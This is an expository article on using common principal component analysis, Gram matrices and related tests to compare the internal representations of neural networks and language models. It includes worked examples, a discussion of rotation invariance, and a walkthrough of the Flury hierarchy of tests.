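# Common principal components and the comparison of AI models' internal representations

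## Covariance matrices, principal axes and model activations

Common principal component analysis (CPCA) is a statistical method for comparing several groups of data that record the same variables. The data in each group usually vary more in some directions than in others. CPCA tests whether these directions, called the principal axes, are the same in every group, while allowing the amount of variation along each axis to differ between groups. Jolliffe's standard textbook, *Principal Component Analysis*, gives an example from anatomy. When researchers measure the same body parts in several closely related species, they may find that the animals within each species differ along a "size" direction and a few "shape" directions. These directions may be the same for all the species even if one species varies mostly in size and another mostly in shape.

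AI models also produce data of this kind. A neural network turns each input into a long list of internal numbers, one for each hidden unit (an artificial neuron in a layer between the input and the output), and over many inputs these lists vary more in some directions than in others. One can therefore look for common axes across several models, or across several stages in the training of one model. How well this works depends largely on whether the hidden units of different models correspond to each other. Unlike a jawbone, which has an obvious counterpart in other species, a hidden unit often has no obvious counterpart in other models.

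### Why researchers compare models from the inside

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values produce networks with different weights, and we can't tell from the weights alone whether the networks have learned the same thing. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the largest principal components of two such networks were similar. But in the second-to-last layer, which has 64 units, the networks shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

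Another reason is to find out what fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, often on a narrow set of data) has changed. Such work is usually called model diffing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) builds on a finding by Minder and colleagues that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on text unrelated to the new task, and that an investigator can work out from the average shift what the fine-tuning was about. One difficulty with model diffing, described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that a feature found in the fine-tuned model need not come from the fine-tuning.

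A finding in one model may not carry over to another. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that representations become more alike as networks grow, even between modalities such as text and images, as if the networks were converging on one statistical model of reality. If this were fully true, results should transfer quite easily between large models, but the evidence is mixed. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that topically related concepts clustered robustly in three of four language models, but that true synonyms in different wording did so in only one. This seems to reflect which words occur together in the models' training text more than a shared grasp of meaning, although the study does not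 settle the question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) also objects that almost all the evidence for convergence consists of aggregate similarity scores over whole datasets, which don't measure what the models do with their representations. CPCA partly addresses this objection. It yields a list of axes and each model's variance along each axis, which shows where the models agree but not what a model does with any of the axes. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) that similar representations can yield different outputs, and that similar outputs can come from different representations.

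### The activation matrix and its covariance

Run n inputs through a model, stop at one layer, and record the value of every hidden unit. The activation matrix X holds the results, with one row per input and one column per hidden unit. If the layer has p units, X has n rows and p columns. Here is a toy layer with two units and five inputs:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, centred | Unit 2, centred |
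|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| b | 5 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| c | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 3 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| e | 1 | 4 | −3 | −1 |

Centring the matrix means subtracting each unit's average over the inputs (4 for unit 1, 5 for unit 2). From here on, X is the centred matrix. Because centring removes the averages, an analysis of covariance alone, with each model centred on its own mean, would miss the shift that Minder and colleagues found, which is a difference between two models' average activations.

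The covariance matrix is

Σ = X′X / (n − 1),

where X′ is the transpose of X, that is, X with its rows and columns exchanged. It is a units-by-units table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries measure how far two units rise and fall together. In the example unit 1 has variance (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, and so does unit 2. Their covariance is (3 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. With a semicolon between rows, Σ = [5 3; 3 5].

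An eigenvector of Σ is a direction v that the matrix stretches without turning, so that Σv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. For the toy layer, Σ maps (1, 1) to (8, 8) and (1, −1) to (2, −2), so both are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 8 and 2. Scaled to length one, they are the layer's principal axes, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. In the table, input a lies at (3 + 1)/√2 = 2√2 along the first axis, b, d and e each lie at 2√2 or −2√2, and c lies at zero. The squares of these positions sum to 32, so the variance is 32/4 = 8, which matches the first eigenvalue.

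The total variance is 10 whether one adds up the units (5 + 5) or the axes (8 + 2). Unlike the separate units, the axes show that 80 per cent of the variation consists of the two units rising and falling together, and the rest of one rising as the other falls. A layer with p units always has p such axes at right angles to each other, though some may carry no variance. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds these axes and ranks them by eigenvalue.

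### The Gram matrix

Multiplying X the other way round gives the Gram matrix XX′, an inputs-by-inputs table of dot products between centred activations. In the example, the entry for inputs a and b is 3·1 + 1·3 = 6, which is positive because their centred activations point in similar directions. The entry for a and e, whose centred activations point in exactly opposite directions, is −10.

The singular value decomposition connects the two tables. Any centred activation matrix of rank r can be split as

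X = U S V′,

where S is a diagonal matrix of r positive numbers, the singular values, and U and V have r columns each, all of length one and at right angles to the other columns in the same matrix. U has one row per input and V has one row per unit. Since U′U and V′V are both identity matrices, they drop out of the products:

X′X = V S U′U S V′ = V S² V′

XX′ = U S V′V S U′ = U S² U′

X′X and the Gram matrix XX′ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, which are the squares of the singular values of X. Dividing them by n − 1 gives the non-zero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The axes of the covariance matrix are the columns of V, which are directions over units, and those of the Gram matrix are the columns of U, which are patterns over inputs.

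In the toy layer, the Gram matrix has eigenvalues 32, 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the first two are four times the earlier 8 and 2. The eigenvector for 32 is (1, 1, 0, −1, −1)/2, which gives inputs a and b the opposite sign from d and e. Each column of U lists the inputs' positions along the matching axis in V, rescaled to length one, so it adds no new information.

Two models' covariance matrices can be compared entry by entry only if unit 1 represents the same thing in both models, and likewise for every other unit. According to *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), networks from independent training runs have no common neuron index, so their units may be in a different order or be rotated mixtures of one another. Gram matrices can be compared without such an index, as long as both models receive the same inputs. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026)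 describes comparing responses to shared inputs as a way to study learned structure without assuming that coordinates correspond.

### The common principal components model

Suppose that the variables do correspond, and that there are k groups with covariance matrices Σ₁ to Σₖ. The common principal components (CPC) model is the hypothesis that

Σᵢ = B Lᵢ B′ for every group i.

B is an orthogonal matrix shared by all the groups, and its columns are the common axes. Each Lᵢ is a diagonal matrix of group i's variances along those axes. Flury (1986), in *Asymptotic Theory for Common Principal Component Analysis*, gives an equivalent condition, that one orthogonal matrix diagonalizes all the covariance matrices.

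A second model might have covariance matrix [5 −3; −3 5]. Its axes are again (1, 1) and (1, −1), but now the variances are 2 and 8. The CPC model holds for the pair even though the axis with the larger variance in one model has the smaller variance in the other, because the hypothesis doesn't require the order to agree. A third model with covariance matrix [8 0; 0 2] has the same eigenvalues as the first, but its axes lie along the individual units, so the hypothesis fails for the first and third models. Matching eigenvalues are therefore no evidence of common axes. When the matrices are known exactly, a quick check is to multiply them in both orders, because two covariance matrices share a full set of axes exactly when the two products are equal.

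In 1979 Krzanowski published a method for comparing principal component analyses of the same variables in two groups, and outlined how to extend it to more. He emphasized geometry and offered the method as a descriptive tool. Bernard Flury stated the CPC model in a 1984 paper and supplied procedures to estimate and test it. In his 1988 book, he treated the model as the middle level of a hierarchy of hypotheses that runs from equal covariance matrices to unrelated ones.

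The CPC model was attractive partly because it needs fewer parameters. With five variables, a covariance matrix has 15 separate numbers, so two groups need 30. Under the CPC model they need 20: ten to fix the common axes and five variances for each group. Boente, Pires and Rodrigues (2002), in *Influence functions and outlier detection under the common principal components model*, applied the model to five measurements on 100 leaves of one variety of chestnut tree and 47 of another. Using estimates that resist outliers, they found that the two varieties had similar axes but different amounts of variation, and judged the model adequate. Classical PCA on the same leaves did not support that conclusion, because several outliers had shifted the axes.

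Researchers also use the method to separate signal from the peculiarities of single datasets. In *Cross-study analyses of microbial abundance using generalized common factor methods*, Hayes, Langille and Gu (2023) looked for common axes in counts of microbes from different studies, assuming that variation common to all the studies is probably biological and the rest probably comes from laboratory conditions. This assumption is reasonable for microbes but less safe for language models, where common structure may come from overlapping training text.

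Taken literally, the CPC model is also very strict, since it requires all groups to have identical axes. *A hierarchical eigenmodel for pooled covariance estimation* (2008) argues that the choice between identical and unrelated axes is often too extreme, and proposes a model in which the axes of different groups are similar but not identical.

### Common axes and common subspaces

Groups can share the subspace spanned by their leading principal axes without sharing the axes themselves, so a common subspace is a weaker condition than common axes. For example, two models might each have three hidden units, with unit 3 hardly varying. The leading axes lie along units 1 and 2 in one model, and along their sum and difference in the other. Both models vary almost entirely in the same plane, but they have no axis in common within it. If the columns of B₁ and B₂ are the two models' leading axes,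 common axes means that B₁ = B₂, up to the order and sign of the columns. A common subspace requires only that B₂ = B₁Q for some orthogonal matrix Q, which is a rotation or reflection inside the subspace.

The distinction matters most when eigenvalues are close together. The matrices [5.1 0; 0 4.9] and [5 0.1; 0.1 5] have identical eigenvalues and each entry differs by only 0.1, yet their principal axes are 45 degrees apart. Jolliffe gives the general rule that a set of nearly equal eigenvalues, well separated from the rest, defines a stable subspace, but the individual directions within it are unstable. Sampling noise alone might therefore make two models fail an axis-by-axis comparison. Interpreting an individual axis across models requires them to share that axis, but a shared subspace is enough for compressing their activations into one common set of dimensions.

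Fujioka (1993), in *An Approximate Test for Common Principal Component Subspaces in Two Groups*, notes that the common subspace in Flury's work need not be the one with the most variance. Fujioka tests the narrower hypothesis that the leading axes of two groups span the same subspace. On four skull measurements from 82 male and 60 female voles, the test did not reject the hypothesis that the first two axes of each sex span the same plane.

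Krzanowski's method measures how far apart two such subspaces are. The first q axes of each group form the columns of B₁ and B₂, and the q eigenvalues of B₁′B₂B₂′B₁ are the squared cosines of the angles between the subspaces. The largest eigenvalue gives the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The eigenvalues add up to at most q, which they reach when the subspaces coincide. Jolliffe applied the method to seven body measurements of students from different years, with q = 3 and about 30 students a year. The three angles between the 1982 and 1983 subspaces were 2.0, 25.2 and 83.0 degrees. Their squared cosines add up to about 1.83 out of 3, compared with an average of 9/7, or about 1.29, for two random subspaces of that size. In the nearest simulated tables, which are for samples of 50, even a third angle close to 90 degrees is compatible with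 no real difference, so the students' data can't show whether the two years' subspaces really differ.

The smallest angle alone can overstate how well two sets of directions align, but work on neural networks sometimes relies on it. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) computes the covariance matrices of a network's hidden activations on two parts of a dataset, keeps enough axes to cover a fixed share of the variance, such as 95 per cent, and uses the cosine of the smallest angle as its alignment score. This score is 1 if the two sets have even one direction in common, however much the others differ. For the students of 1982 and 1983 it would be 0.999, even though another pair of directions is almost at right angles.

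## Deciding what the models have in common: hidden units or inputs

Comparing covariance matrices requires matching hidden units, while comparing Gram matrices requires matching inputs. CPCA uses covariance matrices, so it does not need matching inputs. Reordering the inputs leaves a covariance matrix unchanged, and a fresh sample from the same source changes it only by sampling error. Whether the hidden units match depends mostly on how the models are related.

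### Models with shared coordinates

The simplest comparison involves one model and several kinds of data, because the hidden units are the same throughout and the columns correspond automatically. Wang, Bhate and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-context principal component analysis*, collected language-model embeddings of the word "human" from sentences in Project Gutenberg books. They sorted them into ten groups, by science or fiction and by twenty-year period from 1800 to 1900. The sentences in different groups don't have to be paired. The method models each group's covariance matrix as Σᵢ = A Bᵢ A′ with Bᵢ diagonal, which is the CPC model without requiring the axes to be orthogonal. Wang and colleagues interpret one of the axes as a debate between humans as a species and humans as citizens. It appears in science texts after *On the Origin of Species* and in fiction from 1880 to 1900.

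Shared hidden units make it possible to compare activations by unit, but do not require it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, looked for what a model's activations have in common across eleven languages. The hidden units were the same for every language, but the researchers matched the activations by input. They translated 4,146 English samples into ten other languages and used generalized CCA (GCCA), which finds patterns over inputs that every language's activations can reproduce by a linear readout. They wanted the shared meaning, and covariance matrices can't show whether a sentence and its translation have corresponding activations. Shuffling the Japanese sentences against the French ones would leave both covariance matrices unchanged but destroy the match between translations.

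Checkpoints of one training run also share coordinates, as do a base model and its fine-tuned versions. Training adjusts each weight in place, so unit 17 at the end corresponds to unit 17 at the start. Averaging the weights of several models relies on this. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, note that averaging works when the models have a common starting point, typically because researchers fine-tuned them all from one base checkpoint. CPCA allows the checkpoints to receive different inputs, but the inputs should come from the same distribution, or a change in the data will look like a change in the model.

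Column j is the same unit in both checkpoints of a network, but the unit's role may change between them. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that ordinary gradient training can produce codes that keep drifting among arrangements that serve the task equally well. So if CPCA finds that the axes of two checkpoints differ, the activations have changed, but what the network can do may not have.

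### Models without shared coordinates

Two training runs of one architecture from different random starts give matrices of the same size but no common order of units. *Convergent Learning* (2015) explains that reordering the units in a layer, and their outgoing weights to match, produces an equivalent network. Since the random start gives no unit a particular role, there is no reason to expect the same feature in the same column in both runs.

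Transformers, the architecture of most language models, allow much more than reordering. Each block of a transformer reads from a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its result back to it. We can rotate the stream, so that each row x of activations becomes xQ for some orthogonal matrix Q (from here on, "rotation" includes reflection). If we then replace every weight matrix W that reads the stream with Q′W, the block computes exactly what it did before, because xQQ′W = xW. We also multiply every matrix that writes to the stream on the right by Q, so that the additions are rotated too.

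The only other operation on the stream is normalization. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the list by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation does not change. So once the learned scale factors have been moved into the neighbouring weight matrices, the rotated model gives the same outputs as the original. *QuaRot* (2024) credits this theorem to Ashkboos and colleagues. An alternative, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out one direction in the stream. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), a model with LayerNorm can be rotated without changing its outputs only after it is converted to an equivalent RMSNorm form.

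*ARO* (2026) adds that Q must be the same in the embeddings, every layer and the output head. The layers of one transformer therefore share coordinates along the residual stream, so CPCA can compare them with each other but not with the layers of another training run. There is less freedom inside a block because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. A rotation just before it, unlike a permutation, would generally change the result.

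*Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) reports that rotations aligned independently trained convolutional networks well. But a permutation is a special case of a rotation, so the networks' axes may have been arbitrarily rotated or their units only reordered. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tested this on image classifiers and found that networks from different random starts were more alike in their own unit axes than in rotated ones, with similarity falling gradually as the rotation grew. The same was true between two architectures and between networks trained on different datasets. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reaches the more mixed conclusion that the choice of axes matters to a network's accuracy but no single choice is necessary.

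For networks like these, it may be reasonable to match the units first and then apply CPCA to the reordered columns. *Convergent Learning* matches units in the usual way, by correlating those of one network with those of the other, which already requires giving both networks the same inputs. This approach is less promising for a transformer's residual stream, because no nonlinearity acts on its coordinates individually.

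Models with different architectures may have covariance matrices of different sizes. Gabriel and colleagues compared five small language models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 1,536 hidden dimensions, and Pythia-1.4B, with 2,048, so no single matrix B can diagonalize both models' covariance matrices. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, pad the narrower models with columns of zeros, and Gabriel and colleagues reduce each model to the same number of principal components. Both steps make the matrices the same size, but neither makes column j mean the same thing in each model. Mamba-1.4B, another of the five models, has 2,048 dimensions like Pythia but isn't a transformer. Width is also partly arbitrary. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to widen a transformer's residual stream without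 changing what the model computes.

### Why free rotation empties the hypothesis

For any separately trained models of equal width, there is always some rotation of each model that gives them common axes. Finding such rotations and then applying CPCA therefore can't show whether the models have anything in common.

Let model i have covariance matrix Σᵢ = Vᵢ Lᵢ Vᵢ′, where the columns of Vᵢ are its principal axes and Lᵢ is the diagonal matrix of its variances. Every covariance matrix can be written this way. Rotating the model by Qᵢ turns Xᵢ into XᵢQᵢ, and so turns Σᵢ into Qᵢ′ΣᵢQᵢ. Now choose Qᵢ = Vᵢ:

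Vᵢ′ Σᵢ Vᵢ = Vᵢ′Vᵢ Lᵢ Vᵢ′Vᵢ = Lᵢ.

The result is diagonal for every model, so the CPC hypothesis holds, with the coordinate axes as the common axes. The proof assumes nothing about the models except that they have equal width, so a table of random noise with the right number of columns would also satisfy the hypothesis.

Take the toy layer from the previous section, with Σ₁ = [5 3; 3 5], and a second model with Σ₂ = [6 2; 2 3]. The two products are Σ₁Σ₂ = [36 19; 28 21] and Σ₂Σ₁ = [36 28; 19 21]. They differ, so the models have no common set of axes as they stand. Σ₁ has variances 8 and 2 along its axes, as before. The axes of Σ₂ are (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5, with variances 7 and 2. Rotating each model onto its own axes gives

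[8 0; 0 2] and [7 0; 0 2],

and now the axes agree perfectly. Listing the second model's axes in the opposite order gives [2 0; 0 7] instead, so even the pairing of one model's main axis with the other's is a free choice. Nor do the common axes have to be the coordinate axes. With Qᵢ = VᵢB′, the rotated covariance matrices become BLᵢB′, and B can be any orthogonal matrix one likes.

If we can rotate each model's hidden space freely, the only features of its covariance matrix that stay fixed are the eigenvalues, which are the variances along its principal components. Rotation can make two covariance matrices equal exactly when they have the same list of eigenvalues, and proportional exactly when the lists are proportional. Either condition can fail, so we can test it, but the test compares how evenly the models spread their variance, not the directions in which they vary. To compare directions,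 we need information from outside the covariance matrices to fix the rotations.

### Common axes among the inputs

The inputs can supply that information. If every model receives the same n inputs in the same order, each has an n-by-n Gram matrix whatever its width, and rotation has no effect on it:

(XQ)(XQ)′ = XQQ′X′ = XX′.

In the toy layer, the Gram entry for inputs a and b was 6. Rotating onto the principal axes changes the two inputs' activations to (2√2, √2) and (2√2, −√2), but their dot product is still 8 − 2 = 6. Conversely, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that two sets of activations have the same Gram matrix only if a rotation takes one to the other. Moving from covariance matrices to Gram matrices therefore discards only the orientation of the activations.

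The hypothesis is now that XᵢXᵢ′ = U Dᵢ U′ for every model i. The columns of U are patterns over the inputs, which all the models share, and the diagonal matrix Dᵢ holds the weight of each pattern in model i. Suppose a model with three units receives the toy layer's five inputs. Its unit 1 has the centred values (1, 1, 0, −1, −1), and units 2 and 3 both have (2, −2, 0, 2, −2). Its covariance matrix is three by three, so it can't be compared with the toy layer's. But the two models distinguish the inputs in the same two ways, with different weights. Both Gram matrices have the eigenvectors (1, 1, 0, −1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, 0, 1, −1)/2, with eigenvalues 32 and 8 in the toy layer and 4 and 32 in the wider model.

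A model with a single unit and values (1, 0, 0, 0, −1) would break the pattern, because its only axis is an equal mixture of those two. No rotation could restore it, so the hypothesis can once again be false.

Food scientists took the same approach to tasting panels in which each assessor scores the products on their own list of attributes, so one assessor's columns don't correspond to another's. *A Hierarchy of Models for Analysing Sensory Data* (Qannari, Wakeling and MacFie, 1995) rebuilt part of Flury's hierarchy for such panels by replacing covariance matrices with Gram matrices, which it calls association matrices. The hypotheses are that these matrices are equal, are proportional, or have common axes with different weights.

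Qannari and colleagues tried all three models on data from seven assessors and eight yoghurts. The total lack of fit was 0.998 under equality, 0.941 under proportionality and 0.690 under common axes. Assessor E's weights were 0.660 on the first axis and 0.116 on the second, while assessor F's were 0.240 and 0.365. The improvement is suggestive, but common axes with free weights can't fit worse than equal matrices, because they leave more numbers to adjust. The researchers made no distributional assumptions and had no significance test for judging how much of the improvement could be due to chance.

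Comparing models by their inputs requires giving them the same inputs. Language models may split the same sentence into different tokens, so researchers must decide what counts as the same input. Gabriel and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in each text. This seemed the safest choice for the four transformers, but they warn that it may put Mamba at a disadvantage, because Mamba's last token separated the categories of text better.

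The result also depends on which inputs the researcher chose, since a common axis is now a pattern over those particular inputs. Gabriel and colleagues measured how closely their models agreed on the distances between ten categories of text, and found an average correlation of 0.914. Much of this agreement came from source code and non-English text, which every model placed far from everything else. Without those two categories the correlation was 0.808, and shuffling the category labels within each model still gave 0.627 on average. In the same way, a few unusual inputs can produce a strong common axis that reflects little more than the models' shared ability to tell code from prose.

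Once the common axes are known, we can also use them with new inputs. If u is a common axis and s² is its eigenvalue in one model, then v = X′u/s is the corresponding direction over that model's hidden units, and we can project the activations of any new input onto v. For example, the pattern (1, 1, 0, −1, −1)/2 corresponds to the direction (1, 1)/√2 in the toy layer and to unit 1 alone in the three-unit model.

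### Choosing which differences to ignore

Using Gram matrices means treating two models as the same if they differ only by a rotation. Klabunde and colleagues list six kinds of transformation that researchers commonly ignore: permutations, rotations, uniform rescaling, invertible linear maps, shifts by a constant vector, and invertible linear maps combined with shifts. A method can't detect the transformations it ignores, so choosing which ones to ignore means making an assumption about which differences matter.

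A comparison that ignores only permutations disregards the order of the units and keeps everything else, including what each unit responds to. This suits layers where individual units are meaningful. It is too strict for a residual stream, because two models can have identical outputs even when their residual streams differ by an arbitrary rotation.

Ignoring rotations keeps the distances and angles between inputs but discards the identity of the units. Klabunde and colleagues point out that this makes no sense for word embeddings built so that each axis runs between two opposites, such as "bright" and "dark". *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) raises a related objection about images. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way is a rotation, so it doesn't change a score such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares Gram matrices, but it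 destroys the spatial structure that a convolutional network relies on.

Ignoring every invertible linear map goes much further. Kornblith and colleagues attribute the argument for this to Raghu and colleagues, who reason that the next layer's weights could undo any such map, so the network would work as before. But these maps can stretch some directions and shrink others. One of them, whitening, gives every retained direction a variance of one, which removes the differences in variance that CPCA is meant to measure. All that remains is the set of patterns over inputs that a linear readout can recover from each model.

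Kornblith and colleagues prove that if two models have at least as many hidden units as there are inputs, and their activation matrices have full rank, no measure that ignores invertible linear maps can tell them apart, because some invertible matrix A satisfies XA = Y exactly. With 1,000 prompts and 2,048 hidden dimensions, any two models could look identical to such a measure. They also point out that training is sensitive to scale, since gradient descent learns first along the input directions with the most variance. They recommend measures that ignore only rotations and uniform rescaling, and Saha and colleagues likewise treat rotation as a middle ground. This seems the right default for an analysis modelled on CPCA, because it keeps the variances.

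Centring discards shifts, including the kind that Minder and colleagues found after fine-tuning. Such shifts can carry information that the model uses. Zheng and colleagues moved a model's activations by 0.3 per cent of their length, in the direction from the average for Japanese, Korean or Vietnamese to the average for English, and every response switched to English.

Other changes besides rotation can also leave a network's function the same. Suppose someone duplicates unit 1 of the toy layer and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. The network still computes the same function, but the Gram entry for inputs a and b rises from 6 to 9, and the leading axis among the inputs turns by about 12 degrees. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in networks with one hidden layer, all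 such changes reduce to adding, duplicating and scaling features. Gram matrices can be almost uncorrelated between networks that compute exactly the same function, and very similar between networks that compute different ones. This ambiguity grows with the number of spare units and shrinks under conditions that favour small weights, which can single out one geometry for a given function.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found a similar ambiguity without any spare units. In their example, four units prefer directions spaced evenly around a circle. Rotating all four preferred directions by 45 degrees raises the dot product between the responses to neighbouring inputs from 0 to 0.5, but a linear readout recovers the input perfectly either way. Different principal axes among the inputs are therefore weak evidence that two models do different things.

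The table below lists a method for each kind of comparison. One is Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that brings one model's activations closest to another's on the same inputs.

| Models compared | Do the hidden units correspond? | Same inputs needed? | Usable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model on several data distributions | Yes | No | CPCA on the covariance matrices; GCCA on paired inputs if the question is whether matching inputs are represented alike |
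| Checkpoints or fine-tuned versions of one run | Yes | No, but they should come from the same distribution | CPCA on the covariance matrices |
| Separately trained models of one architecture | No; units may be reordered or the space rotated | Yes | Common axes of the Gram matrices; Procrustes alignment; where single units are meaningful, unit matching followed by CPCA |
| Models of different architecture or width | No; the covariance matrices may differ in size | Yes | Common axes of the Gram matrices; GCCA; Procrustes alignment after padding or reduction to equal width |

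## Testing whether covariance matrices are equal, proportional or share axes

Checkpoints of one training run share coordinates, so we can compare their covariance matrices directly. But each matrix is estimated from a finite set of inputs, so even two batches of text given to the same checkpoint would produce slightly different matrices, with slightly different axes. The classical tests compare the observed difference with the difference expected from sampling error alone.

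### The test of equality

The standard test of equality is a likelihood-ratio test. It compares how well one covariance matrix for all the groups explains the data with how well a separate matrix for each group does. For normally distributed data, Turgeon, in *Test for Covariances*, shows that the comparison reduces to determinants. Let Sᵢ be the sample covariance matrix of group i, let nᵢ be one less than its number of rows, and let N be the total of the nᵢ. The pooled matrix S is the average of the Sᵢ, weighted by nᵢ. The statistic is

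M = N log det S − (n₁ log det S₁ + … + nₖ log det Sₖ).

A matrix's determinant is the product of its eigenvalues, so it measures the volume of the data cloud. Pooling clouds of different shapes gives a cloud larger than their geometric average, which makes M positive. M is zero only when all the Sᵢ are identical. If the true matrices are equal, M approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (k − 1)p(p + 1)/2 degrees of freedom, the number of extra parameters that separate matrices require.

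In small samples M tends to come out too large. George Box's correction multiplies it by 1 − c, where

c = (1/n₁ + … + 1/nₖ − 1/N) · (2p² + 3p − 1) / (6(p + 1)(k − 1)).

Turgeon applies the test to two groups of ten pieces of plastic film, each piece measured for tear resistance, gloss and opacity. M is 4.90, or 4.02 after the correction, which is below the 5 per cent threshold of 12.59 on six degrees of freedom. There is therefore no evidence that the matrices differ, although with ten pieces per group the test would have detected only a large difference.

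### The test of common axes

Equality is a much stronger hypothesis than common axes. The earlier covariance matrices [5 3; 3 5] and [5 −3; −3 5] have common axes, but if two samples with n₁ = n₂ = 100 had these covariance matrices, the corrected M would be about 88 on three degrees of freedom, and the test would firmly reject equality.

The test of the common principal components (CPC) model ignores differences in variance. Its statistic is the sum over the groups of

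nᵢ log( det diag(B′SᵢB) / det Sᵢ ),

where B holds the estimated common axes and "diag" means keeping the diagonal of a matrix and setting everything else to zero. Finding B takes an iterative algorithm, which chooses the axes that make this sum as small as possible. For the pair above, B′SᵢB is already diagonal in both groups, and the statistic is zero.

The statistic also measures the correlation that remains after each group's data are projected onto the common axes. If Rᵢ is the correlation matrix of group i's projected scores, the ratio of determinants is 1/det Rᵢ. With two axes and a correlation r between the scores, it is 1/(1 − r²). If the axes are common to all the populations, the scores are uncorrelated in each population, and any correlation in the sample is noise.

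Under the CPC hypothesis, the statistic is approximately chi-square with (k − 1)p(p − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. The documentation of IMSL's *KPRIN*, a routine for computing common principal components, gives this count. It follows because an orthogonal matrix of axes has p(p − 1)/2 free parameters, and the hypothesis replaces k such matrices with one.

### The Flury hierarchy

Flury ordered these hypotheses so that each implies all those below it. Equal matrices are also proportional, and proportional matrices have common axes. The hierarchy also includes partial agreement, written CPC(q), in which the groups share q axes and each has its own remaining axes.

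| Hypothesis | Meaning | Number of parameters | With p = 3, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | One covariance matrix for all groups | p(p + 1)/2 | 6 |
| Proportional | One matrix, multiplied by a constant in each group | p(p + 1)/2 + k − 1 | 9 |
| All axes common (CPC) | Same axes, free variances | p(p − 1)/2 + kp | 15 |
| Some axes common, CPC(q) | q axes shared, the rest free | p(p − 1)/2 + kp + (k − 1)(p − q)(p − q − 1)/2 | 18, for q = 1 |
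| Unrelated | A separate matrix for each group | kp(p + 1)/2 | 24 |

No model has exactly p − 1 common axes, because the last axis must be at right angles to the others and so would be common too. We can test any hypothesis against any weaker one, with degrees of freedom equal to the difference in their numbers of parameters.

*Hierarchical Comparison of Genetic Variance-Covariance Matrices. I. Using the Flury Hierarchy* (Phillips and Arnold, 1999) describes three ways of choosing a level of the hierarchy. The step-up rule starts from "unrelated" and tests each hypothesis against the one just below it, stopping at the first rejection. The jump-up rule also works upwards but tests every hypothesis directly against "unrelated". The third way, which Flury recommended, is to choose the level with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC). AIC penalizes each model by two points per parameter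 and doesn't give a p-value.

### An example with vole skulls

A published run of the analysis, *Compare Covariance Matrices using Flury's Hierarchy of Tests*, uses the length, width and height of vole skulls. There are four groups, the males and females of two species. The output gives these results:

| Hypothesis | Chi-square against unrelated | p | Chi-square against the next level down | p | AIC |
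|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 53.87 (18 df) | < 0.0001 | 0.69 (3 df) | 0.876 | 53.87 |
| Proportional | 53.18 (15 df) | < 0.0001 | 37.71 (6 df) | < 0.0001 | 59.18 |
| CPC | 15.47 (9 df) | 0.079 | 8.45 (3 df) | 0.038 | 33.47 |
| CPC(1) | 7.02 (6 df) | 0.319 | 7.02 (6 df) | 0.319 | 31.02 |
| Unrelated | | | | | 36.00 |

The test clearly rejects equality and proportionality, but the number of common axes depends on the rule used to choose a model. The jump-up rule selects all three axes as common, because testing CPC against "unrelated" gives p = 0.079. The step-up rule selects only one, because the step from CPC(1) to CPC gives p = 0.038. AIC is also lowest for one common axis.

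The rules disagree because they judge the same evidence using different numbers of degrees of freedom. The chi-square of 15.47 is the sum of the two steps below it, 7.02 and 8.45. Most of the misfit comes from the step between CPC and CPC(1), which has three degrees of freedom, and its 8.45 exceeds the 5 per cent threshold of 7.81. The jump-up rule includes the other step too, which adds six degrees of freedom but only 7.02 to the chi-square. This raises the threshold to 16.92, above the total of 15.47.

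AIC penalises each added parameter by two points. Freeing the other two axes adds three parameters, for a penalty of six points, and improves the fit by 8.45, so it is worthwhile. Freeing the remaining axis as well adds another twelve points to the penalty but improves the fit by only 7.02. The equivalent significance level falls as more parameters are added, from about 16 per cent for one to 11 per cent for three and 3.5 per cent for nine. AIC is therefore more lenient than a 5 per cent test towards small additions to a model and stricter towards large ones.

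In the top row of the table, the test of equality against proportionality gives p = 0.876. This high p-value doesn't support equality, because it only means that equality fits about as well as proportionality, which fits very badly. Phillips and Arnold warn that a test between two levels has no real meaning if the lower level is false.

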